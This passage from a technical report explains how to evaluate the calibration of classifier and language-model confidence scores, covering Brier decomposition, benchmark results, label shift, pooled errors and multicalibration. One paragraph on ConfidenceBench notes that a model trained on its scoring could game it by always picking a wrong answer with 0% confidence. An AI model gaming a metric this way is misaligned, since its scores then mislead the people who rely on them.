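| 0.6 for every yes case, 0.4 for every no case | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
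| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second system separates yes from no perfectly, but its probabilities are much too close to 0.5, so a user who acts only above 0.7 would never act. The third is perfectly calibrated but wrong a fifth of the time. Because their Brier scores are identical, only splitting the score into calibration and refinement shows that the second system needs recalibration and the third needs better information.

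The split is exact only if all the cases in a group have the same score. The noise that inflates ECE also affects it. If every case has its own score, each f is 0 or 1, and the whole penalty counts as reliability. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fitting an isotonic curve to the test cases and using its values as the frequencies. On a breast-cancer dataset, a model made of many decision trees had a lower AUROC than a logistic regression (0.574 against 0.601) but a slightly better log loss (0.155 against 0.156). The split showed why: the trees were much better calibrated and only slightly worse at discrimination.

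### A low Brier score is not evidence of calibration

The uncertainty term can make up most of the Brier score. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's messages are toxic and a program gives every message a 5% chance of being toxic. The program overstates the risk fivefold and doesn't separate toxic messages from the rest, but its Brier score is 0.0115, far below the useful classifier's 0.154.

A high Brier score can likewise come from a perfect forecaster. Hoessly considers three populations in which half of the outcomes are yes. Every case is a fair coin flip in the first, the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the second, and every outcome is certain in the third. A forecaster who states every true chance exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.25 in the first, about 0.17 in the second and 0 in the third. Because the best possible score can differ this much between populations with the same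 base rate, a system's Brier score on one population is little evidence of whether it does better or worse on another. Hoessly recommends comparing models only on the same population and reporting calibration separately.

Calibration errors also have little effect on the Brier score. If every probability is off by 0.1, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.01.

### A calibrated forecaster may know nothing

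Calibration alone is also too weak a test because a calibrated forecaster can be less useful than a miscalibrated one. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.0625.

The 50% forecaster needs to know the base rate to be calibrated, but a forecaster who sees the outcomes along the way doesn't need to know even that.

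In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid considers a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. He proves that the forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero each day, so the differences average out over time. This holds for any infinite selection of days, provided that the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's weather.

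Dawid found this troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and ought to take that possibility seriously. He saw no problem for a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users can modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the facts. A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence of calibration, which must be tested externally.

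Oakes (1985) proved that no set of beliefs can guarantee calibration. For example, an opponent who controls the weather could keep the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and make it rain otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 percentage points away from the observed frequency of rain on days with that forecast, so the forecaster's calibration would never improve.

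Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that the forecaster can defeat this opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random. On any long enough sequence of outcomes, the forecaster can make the average squared gap between forecast and frequency arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, without knowing anything about the weather.

The theorem assumes that

- the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast
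- the forecasts come from a fixed, finite list, such as the multiples of 0.01
- the opponent may know the method and all the earlier forecasts, but not the random draw for the current day

Randomised forecasting guarantees nothing about calibration over a short run. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, in general, the calibration error of the best randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

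Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, sketches a short proof that some randomised forecasting method is almost perfectly calibrated against any plan an opponent makes for the weather. Suppose the opponent first had to reveal the plan, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest value on the list of allowed forecasts, and be almost perfectly calibrated. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do just as well by moving first with a randomised strategy.

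Stricter tests don't solve the problem. A tester could also check calibration on selected days, such as those that follow two dry days, but the survey cites a proof that a forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks. Alvaro Sandroni proved more generally that if a test is decided after a finite number of rounds and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some randomised method can pass it just as reliably without knowing anything, whatever the outcomes. That method may be impractical to compute, though. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably no efficient conventional algorithm can do.

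Calibration tests of zero-shot systems still have value despite these results, because a system that answers a fixed set of questions without seeing any correct answers can't use the strategy. But a service that continually adjusts its scores to its customers' corrections does see the outcomes. Good long-run calibration would then show that the adjustment works, and would be almost no evidence of whether the system understands the inputs.

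### Sharpness and baselines

The usual approach is to require calibration and then prefer the sharpest calibrated forecaster, which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues call "maximising sharpness subject to calibration". Scores are sharp if they lie far from the base rate. A calibrated system's resolution equals the variance of its scores, so the sharpest calibrated system also has the best Brier score. Sharpness is not useful without calibration, since a program that answers 0 or 1 at random is perfectly sharp.

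Recalibration doesn't have to reduce sharpness. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, replacing every 70% with 40% removes the calibration error and keeps the same days grouped together. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each new forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast also lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration term in the long run, even if an opponent picks the weather.

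The other reply is to compare the system with a baseline. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to that of a forecaster who always states the base rate. The running example has a skill of 1 − 0.154 / 0.250 = 0.38, and the base-rate forecaster has a skill of 0. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters. Someone choosing between systems needs such a comparison, even though it doesn't certify that either forecaster knows the true probabilities.

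### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) shows that the choice of baseline matters. The researchers asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Each model went through the questions three times, giving an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. The Brier score compared this probability with whether the answer was right.

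Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which the researchers call the calibrated-random baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows these five and the two best models. The fourth column gives the Brier score of a forecaster with the same accuracy as the model who always stated that accuracy as their confidence.

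| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Always stating own accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
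| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

A random guesser has an advantage on this score because it is wrong three times out of four and always states 25% confidence, so its outcomes are easier to predict than those of a model that is right 60% of the time. A model that was right on 67% of the questions and always stated 67% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.22, worse than the random guesser. The constant baseline in the fourth column is fairer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro about equalled it, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

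The two best models tied at 0.103 for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence scores improved more on a constant confidence, by 0.079 compared with 0.040 for Gemini. Their ECEs don't show which is better calibrated, because with ten bins and 200 questions, even a perfectly calibrated system with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.07. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, with an accuracy of only 70.5%.

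The scoring method also has a flaw, because it is proper for the probability of a given answer but not for the choice of answer. A model could get a perfect Brier score by always choosing a wrong option and giving it 0%. The accuracies suggest that no model did this, but training on this score could teach a model to do it. Brier's original version prevents this by scoring the probabilities of all four options.

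### The Brier score as an average cost

The Brier score also has a meaning for someone who acts on the scores. Suppose a user acts whenever the score reaches a threshold c. This is the right threshold if acting on a no case brings a loss of 2c and failing to act on a yes case brings a loss of 2(1 − c). At a threshold of 0.88, a business loses 1.76 by acting on a no case and 0.24 by failing to act on a yes case, so the expected losses from acting and not acting are equal when the probability of yes is 0.88.

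Averaging the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score. A yes case with score p costs 2(1 − c) only at thresholds c above p, which averages to (1 − p)². A no case costs 2c only at thresholds up to p, which averages to p². *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) relates the Brier score in the same way to the expected loss over a uniform range of operating conditions. The logarithmic score is also an average of costs, but it gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

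This explains why the reliability term of the running example is so small. At a score of 0.9 the true frequency is 0.85, so trusting the score leads to the wrong action only if the threshold is between 0.85 and 0.9. The same is true at a score of 0.1 for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.15. Miscalibration increases the loss only for users with thresholds in these two ranges, and the increase averages 0.002 over all thresholds. At a threshold of 0.88, for example, acting on the 400 cases scored 0.9 gives a total loss of 144, compared with 120 for never acting.

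A single user rarely cares about every threshold. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients and is deadly if missed but easy to treat. One test catches 95% of the sick and wrongly flags half of the healthy. Another catches half of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Doctors would want the first, but if the test results count as probabilities of 0 and 1, it has the worse Brier score, 0.41 against 0.14. Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus the share wrongly treated multiplied by the odds of the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the first test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098.

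Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but think the Brier score can be repaired. They propose averaging the costs only over the thresholds that someone might plausibly use, from a to b. The tester raises every score below a to a, lowers every score above b to b, and computes the Brier score. The tester then subtracts the Brier score that the correct answers would get if adjusted the same way, and divides by b − a.

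In the running example, suppose the user's threshold could be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95. The classifier's average loss over this range is 0.125, the same as that of a program that always outputs 0.5. The classifier's ability to separate yes from no gave it a much better ordinary Brier score, but it doesn't help this user, because the lower loss at thresholds below 0.85 exactly cancels the higher loss between 0.85 and 0.9. Correcting its scores of 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the average loss to 0.118.

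Flores and colleagues' real example is a decision about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on whether to offer it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained a second version of their decision-tree model with an internal threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than the original's, at 0.0415 against 0.0263. But over decision thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than that of the original and of two logistic regressions.

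The tester should choose the range before seeing the results, because the choice takes judgement and a developer could pick a range that makes its own model look better. The method also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If a team can review only 50 tickets a day, the order of the scores matters more than any fixed threshold. Few researchers use proper scores at all. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that fewer than 15% of the papers on yes/no classifiers used one. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences.

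Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a decision at one known threshold doesn't require calibration everywhere. It is enough if scores above the threshold correspond to true chances above it, and scores below it to chances below it. If the base rate may change after the test, they also recommend averaging over a plausible range of base rates. A company that sells a zero-shot system doesn't know its customers' thresholds, so it has good reason to report the ordinary Brier score, which covers all thresholds. A customer who closes tickets automatically above 0.95 would learn more from the average cost over thresholds from 0.90 to 0.98.

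## Why a good result on one population may fail on another

Reliability diagrams, ECEs and Brier scores describe one set of labelled cases. Someone about to use a zero-shot system usually has results only for other people's cases, such as the vendor's own test or an ECE on public datasets. Molas argues that nobody can count on such results to carry over, because Jev gives two companies with different mail the same probability for the same message. On this argument, Jev's probabilities could be wrong for a customer even if they were perfectly calibrated on TypeSafe's own data.

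A spam classifier's scores may still be accurate on another company's mail. That depends on whether the companies differ in the mix of messages, the share that is spam, or what they count as spam.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a system's score were the true chance of spam for every message. About 70% of the messages it scored 0.7 would then be spam at any company, whatever kinds of message the company received. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. As Pampari and Ermon (2020) point out in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, a model that had learned the true relationship between inputs and labels would be calibrated on both populations. For such a system, Molas's conclusion doesn't follow from a difference in mail alone.

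Ordinary calibration only requires a score to be right on average over the inputs that receive it. Suppose a spam filter gives 0.7 to both offers from unknown shops and unexpected invoices. Suppose also that 90% of the offers and 50% of the invoices are spam, whoever receives them.

| Recipient | Offers scored 0.7 | Invoices scored 0.7 | Spam among all messages scored 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
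| School | 100 | 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Wholesaler | 20 | 180 | 108 of 200 (54%) |

At this score, the filter is calibrated for the school but badly overconfident for the wholesaler. More test data from the school wouldn't reveal the problem, because the errors on offers and invoices cancel out there.

Pampari and Ermon show the same effect in a simulation. They trained a small neural network on labelled points and recalibrated it with isotonic regression on points from the same source. Then they changed the distribution of the points but kept the relationship between position and label. Among points scored between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% of the original points were positive, but nearly 100% of the new ones were. On the new points, the recalibrated scores were worse than the scores they replaced.

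A zero-shot system should be judged mainly by how close its probabilities come to the true ones for individual inputs, which ECE doesn't measure. Jev is sometimes far off. Molas cites posts on X in which Jev gave a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin would land heads. The true probability is 0.5 for every customer, so this error doesn't depend on whose data is used.

### When the base rate changes

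No single confidence score can be right for every user if the true probability for the same input differs between them. A message about a waiting parcel may come from a courier or a fraudster, and the text may not show which. The chance that it is spam then depends on how much spam the recipient gets.

Suppose half of a company's 1,000 messages are spam, and a filter gives a score of 0.7 to 70 of the 500 spam messages and 30 of the 500 genuine ones. The score is exactly right, since 70 of these 100 messages are spam. Now suppose only a tenth of the 1,000 messages are spam, but spam and genuine mail each look the same as before. The filter still gives 0.7 to 14% of the spam and 6% of the genuine mail, which is now 14 spam messages and 54 genuine ones. Only about 21% of the messages that score 0.7 are now spam.

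This is label shift, in which the base rates change but the inputs typical of each class don't. Bayes' rule gives the corrected score directly. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

A score of 0.7 that is calibrated on a population with a base rate of one half will be too high on a population with a base rate of one tenth, provided the scores are distributed the same way within each class. The score has odds of 2.33. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the corrected odds are 2.33 / 9 = 0.26, and the corrected probability is 0.26 / 1.26 = 0.21.

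| Score that is right when 50% of cases are yes | Right score at 30% yes | At 10% yes | At 2% yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Under label shift, Molas's "can't" is literally true, because any score strictly between 0 and 1 that is right at one base rate is wrong at every other. If a careful reader could always recognise spam from the text, every true probability would be 0 or 1 and the base rate wouldn't matter, so the argument applies only to ambiguous inputs.

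It also assumes that both companies send the same prompt. If a user adds to the prompt that only one message in ten is spam, an ideal system would return 0.21. The coin example is a reason to doubt that Jev does this reliably, since that prompt already contained the true probability.

### When the base-rate correction is valid

The correction requires the inputs typical of each class to stay the same, which is plausible when the label causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, so in a pandemic the same cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease, as Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Spam also fits fairly well, because a sender decides to write spam before writing the text.

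If the input determines the label, the correction does harm. Suppose a classifier judges whether a product review recommends the product, and the share of recommendations falls from 50% to 10% because the product got worse. An ambiguous review that had a 70% chance of counting as a recommendation still has that chance, because the judgement depends on its text. Lowering its score from 0.7 to 0.21 would make a correct score wrong. The fall in the base rate looks the same in both cases, and Garg and colleagues stress that without some assumption about the kind of shift, the same observations can require different corrections.

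Real shifts often change both how common a class is and what its typical members look like. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* describes a hypothetical bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. The formula raises a complaint score of 0.30 to 0.72. But most of the new complaints would presumably be about the outage, so the typical complaint would change too, and the true probability could be higher or lower than 0.72.

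The old scores must also have been calibrated at a known base rate. They don't have to be the true probability for each input, because label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. (With three or more options, the user multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one and renormalises, so the whole vector has to be calibrated, and top-label calibration isn't enough.)

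On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same amount to every score, here log(1/9) = −2.20. If a system was calibrated before a pure label shift, its calibration slope therefore stays at 1 and only the intercept moves. The model of coronary artery disease that did badly in Innsbruck had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so if it was calibrated where its developers built it, a lower base rate can't fully explain its miscalibration.

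A zero-shot system has no training data whose class shares could supply the old base rate, so it isn't clear which one to use. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* substitutes the implicit prior, the system's average output over a set of unlabelled cases. For a calibrated system, this average equals the base rate. On sentences from financial news, Jev's average probability for "neutral" was 41.0%, while the true share was 59.5%. On the hate-speech posts, the average probability for hate speech was between 44% and 58% for all three typed decision models, while the true share was 30.9%.

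The same study measured how much label shift worsens calibration by resampling five labelled datasets to change the class shares but not the texts within each class. Under moderate shifts, the ECE of most systems rose by less than 0.015 on average, whereas Jev's ECE on the hate-speech posts was 0.279 before any shift. The rises are small compared with the changes in the table above, probably because many scores are close to 1, where the base rate matters least. Errors can also cancel in top-label ECE, because scores for a class that has become rarer are too high and scores for one that has become more common are too low.

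Correcting for the change in base rates lowered Jev's error on the shifted hate-speech posts only from 0.271 to 0.254. This correction used the implicit prior and estimated the new base rates from unlabelled inputs. When the researchers first recalibrated Jev on labelled cases, the error fell to 0.071. Most of the error came from how Jev scored these posts, and the change in base rates added little.

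### Labels and questions that users word differently

Molas's example keeps the definition of spam fixed, but users also disagree about the definition. If one company counts every unsolicited sales pitch as spam and another counts only fraud, a non-fraudulent pitch is certainly spam for the first and certainly not for the second. If both name the option "spam", a system that returns 0.5 for that pitch is wrong for both, and no base-rate correction can help, because the correct answer differs between them.

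Writing the definition into the request is not a reliable remedy, because systems don't always follow it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested open models that accept a short label and a written definition for each option. They generated support tickets whose routing rules appeared only in the definitions. Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, so the meaningful names had been making the models less likely to follow the rules. On ordinary classification tasks, deleting all the definitions changed the accuracy of one version of Laya by less than a percentage point.

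Azizi and colleagues traced the cause to one line of code. Laya writes each option into the model's input as the label followed by the definition. Another open model, VON, writes only the definition, and changing the labels didn't change its probabilities. Changing only that line removed the effect from Laya and created it in VON, whose accuracy then fell from 85% to 23% when a label contradicted its definition. They didn't test Jev, but they cite an earlier study in which renaming Jev's options changed its answers considerably. A company with an unusual definition of spam may therefore get scores that reflect the usual definition.

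Confidence scores can also depend on the list of options. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) published their hypotheses in advance and then made 299,463 calls to Jev. They asked it to choose between the right label and its strongest rival, then added a third option. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The odds would have stayed the same if each probability depended only on the text and the option itself. When both original options were plausible, the typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52, after allowing for Jev's variation between identical calls.

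Adding an option that resembles one of the original two typically shifts the log-odds between them by 0.3, which turns a probability of 0.70 into about 0.63 or 0.76, counting only the original pair. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, enough to turn 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86. One added option hardly changed Jev's overall accuracy or ECE, so the shifts largely average out over many cases. But two teams that ask about the same ticket with different lists of options can get different probabilities for "billing", and at most one can be the true chance. Rajput and colleagues found that asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes the dependence on the list, but picking the option with the highest yes probability lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

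Smaller changes of wording have smaller effects. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of Jev as a grader of other models' answers, found that none of 96 repeated requests changed Jev's decision, but four of 48 paraphrases did. Asking the same two-way question as a Choice instead of a yes/no question changed the probabilities by 0.055 on average. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026), Jev's Choice answers were worse calibrated than its yes/no answers to the same items, as with the workload mentioned earlier, and also worse than its Score answers.

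A calibration result applies to a particular combination of population, question, question type and list of options. A user who renames a label or adds an option has a new system to test, even if the inputs stay the same.

### How pooling hides errors

A single test set usually mixes several niches, and their calibration errors can cancel out. The 1,000 answers in the running example, for instance, could come from two niches of 500, each with the same mix of scores.

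| Score | Yes cases in niche A | Yes cases in niche B | Pooled frequency of yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 15% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The pooled ECE is 0.04 and the pooled diagram shows mild overconfidence, which matches neither niche. The classifier is underconfident in A and overconfident by 15 percentage points at both ends in B.

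The business that profits from acting only when the chance of yes is at least 0.88 would never act based on the pooled frequency of 85%. With the costs from the earlier example, never acting loses 120, and acting on all 400 cases scored 0.9 loses 144. The best policy is to act on those cases in A but not in B, which loses 92, but someone who saw only the pooled results would miss it.

Recalibrating on the pooled cases would change 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.1 to 0.15, and the pooled ECE would fall to 0. The ECE would then be 0.08 in each niche, which is lower than before in B but twice as high in A. The base-rate correction wouldn't help either, because exactly half of the cases in each niche are yes.

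Leaving sampling noise aside, the pooled ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the niches' ECEs, because pooling can cancel errors but can't increase them. A bad pooled result therefore means that at least one niche is as bad or worse, but a good one doesn't guarantee that any particular niche is well calibrated. Small niches are especially easy to miss, like the 20 badly overconfident answers that added only 0.01 to an ECE. Real tasks can differ much more than A and B do, as the results for customer requests and hate-speech posts showed.

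### Calibration within every group

The natural response is to require group calibration, which means that the scores match the observed frequencies within every group on a list, such as each customer or each language. If the groups don't overlap and predictions scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time in each, they will be right 90% of the time in any mix of the groups, provided that the groups themselves don't change. Under that condition, a filter calibrated separately on offers and on invoices would have been calibrated for both the school and the wholesaler.

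But checking calibration only on a few large groups can miss errors inside each one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender who puts little effort into predicting repayment in a poor community and gives everyone there the community's average probability of repaying. The predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, yet members who would almost certainly repay can't get a loan.

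Their stronger requirement, multicalibration, covers every group in a large family of groups that may overlap. For each score v, the average true probability among the members of a group scored v must be within some tolerance α of v. (The formal definition ignores a small fraction of members with rare scores.) The family could contain every group defined by a combination of up to four attributes, such as short German messages with a link from a new sender. Ten yes/no attributes give 4,520 such groups. If one of the groups picks out the community's reliable borrowers, the lender can no longer give them the community's average score.

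Multiaccuracy, a looser version of multicalibration, only requires the average prediction in each group to match the share of yes cases, as *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains. Niches A and B would pass, since the average score and the share of yes cases are both 0.5 in each, although B's scores are badly wrong.

An algorithm can achieve multicalibration by searching the labelled cases for a group and a score where the observed frequency is too far from the score, shifting those scores by the gap, and repeating until it finds no more. In the running example, it might lower niche B's scores of 0.9 to 0.75. Each correction lowers the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, so the corrected scores are at least as accurate overall, by squared error, as the originals. The process ends because that distance can't fall below zero.

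Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of labels needed grows at most in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population, and they also give a method that needs fewer. Long lists are therefore cheap, since going from 50 groups to 4,520 only about doubles the bound. Small groups are expensive, and halving the smallest share multiplies the bound by 64. This matters for anyone with many niches, because most niches are small.

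The guarantee doesn't extend to groups outside the family. Suppose the algorithm has changed the scores of 0.9 in niche A to 0.95, which is right for A as a whole. If half of those messages are German and half are English, and the correct answer is yes for all the German messages and 90% of the English ones, the new score is off by 0.05 for both languages. The algorithm won't correct this unless the family includes the languages.

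The family also cannot include every possible group. Once the outcomes are known, one possible group is all the cases where the answer was yes, and the scores for that group will look too low. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that calibrating the scores on every such group would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small labelled sample. They therefore limit the family to large groups whose members a program can identify from the input.

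If two companies receive the same message, a classifier can't treat them as separate groups, because nothing in the text shows which company received it. A vendor could make each customer a group by adding the customer's name to the input, but would then need labelled cases from every customer.

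## What tests across many tasks have found

A large collection of public datasets is the nearest substitute for labelled cases from all of TypeSafe's customers, which nobody has. Deußer and colleagues assembled 37 such datasets within weeks of Jev's release. They include film reviews, banking queries, school and professional exams, toxic messages, German contract clauses and human ratings of summaries, in more than 200 language varieties. The researchers wrote one request template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from a separate part of the data, and then left it unchanged. They sent 346,009 requests to version 1.13.0 of Jev, at a total cost of less than $10, and sent the same requests to the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B.

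### Several verdicts on the same answers

The ECE for the whole collection depends on how one combines the datasets. All figures below use 15 equal-width bins and come from the same run.

| How the ECEs are combined | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 279,925 Choice answers pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Mean of the 22 Choice datasets | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.213 |
| Mean of all 33 datasets with Choice or yes/no questions | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |
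| Single yes/no questions, pooled | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no labels per request, pooled | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's error is less than half of Qwen's in the first row. The two are tied in the third row, and Jev is the worst of the three in the last row.

The pooled figure counts every answer equally, so large datasets dominate it. Three of them supply 63% of the Choice answers, and Jev did well on all three: Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties (ECE 0.015), IMDB film reviews (0.019), and SIB-200, which sorts sentences by topic (0.045). Its worst result, 0.279, is on Emotion, which sorts 2,000 short texts into six emotions. Emotion makes up less than 1% of the pool, but it has a weight of 1/22 in the unweighted mean and adds 0.013 to it.

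Pooling can also hide errors that cancel, as it did with niches A and B, but cancellation had little effect here. Weighting the 22 ECEs by dataset size gives an average of 0.033, so cancellation accounts for only 0.005 of the difference between 0.061 and 0.028, and the weights account for the rest. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, which left few opposite errors to cancel.

The ECEs for individual datasets range from 0.003, for identifying the language of a text, to 0.279. Half of the datasets are at or below 0.03, but eight are above 0.05, and five of those are above 0.10. Using Jev on a new task is like drawing a dataset at random rather than a single answer, so the mean and spread across datasets are a better guide than the pooled figure. If the new task resembled these datasets, the chance that Jev's scores were off by more than 0.05 on average would be a little over a third.

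The comparison between Jev and Qwen depends on a few datasets and how they are weighted, so a defensible summary could favor either model. Belebele accounts for 39% of the pooled Choice answers, and Jev's ECE on it is 0.015, compared with 0.081 for Qwen. In the average over 33 datasets, Belebele has the same weight as AGB-DE, a set of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, on which Jev's ECE is 0.264 and Qwen's is 0.070.

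### Calibration error and difficulty

Jev's ECE tended to be higher on datasets where its accuracy was lower. Across the 22 Choice datasets, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because a score can't exceed 1 and so the average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate. The third column of the table shows the ECE of a program that gives the same answers as Jev but always with a score of 1.

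| Dataset | Jev's accuracy | ECE if every score were 1 | Jev's ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language identification | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.885 | 0.115 | 0.077 |
| Reading in 122 language varieties (Belebele) | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 0.839 | 0.161 | 0.014 |
| Textual inference, mostly African languages (AfriXNLI) | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.165 |
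| Emotion | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.279 |

The lowest ECE in the collection is therefore almost no evidence of good calibration, since a program that claimed certainty every time would have had nearly the same ECE. The results on Belebele and C-Eval are much stronger evidence, because Jev made many errors on them and its scores allowed for those errors. Calibration doesn't depend only on a task's difficulty. Jev was more accurate on AG News than on C-Eval, but its ECE was more than five times as high.

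The ECE of 0.015 on Belebele covers all its language varieties together, but Jev's accuracy ranges from 97.2% for English to 37.4% for Nigerian Fulfulde. A low pooled ECE doesn't show that Jev's confidence fell as much as its accuracy in each language. The ECE of 0.165 on AfriXNLI, where 16 of the 18 languages are African, is a reason to doubt that it did.

### Opposite errors on yes/no questions

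On eight datasets with single yes/no questions, Jev's average probability of yes was 0.465, but the right answer was yes in 51.8% of cases. This difference of 0.053 accounts for nearly all of the ECE, so the scores were too low in nearly every bin. Deußer and colleagues call the scores slightly underconfident, but that describes only the yes answers. The no answers were overconfident, because underestimating the probability of yes means overestimating the probability of no.

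A threshold of 0.5 then misses many yes cases. On 116 messages that might contain a prompt injection (text written to hijack an AI system), every message Jev flagged was an attack, but it flagged only half of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.982, so its scores ranked attacks above harmless messages almost perfectly, and the threshold was too high.

When one request asked about many labels, the error went the other way, and the probabilities of yes were too high. GoEmotions, for example, needs a yes/no answer for each of 28 emotions, of which only one or two usually apply. Over all such requests, the average probability of yes was 0.209, but the observed frequency was 0.041. For a list of 28 labels, those averages correspond to about six expected labels when roughly one is correct. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't account for a yes to "anger" making a yes to the other 27 less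 likely.

Since Jev answers the questions independently, the number of questions in a request shouldn't matter by itself, and the rarity of yes answers is probably the bigger cause. The German contract clauses support this, since each comes with a single question, whether the clause is void, and only 4.9% are. Scores that were too low could contribute at most 0.049 to the ECE of 0.264, so most of it must come from scores that were too high. Single questions were therefore "underconfident" when pooled, even though at least one dataset had the opposite error.

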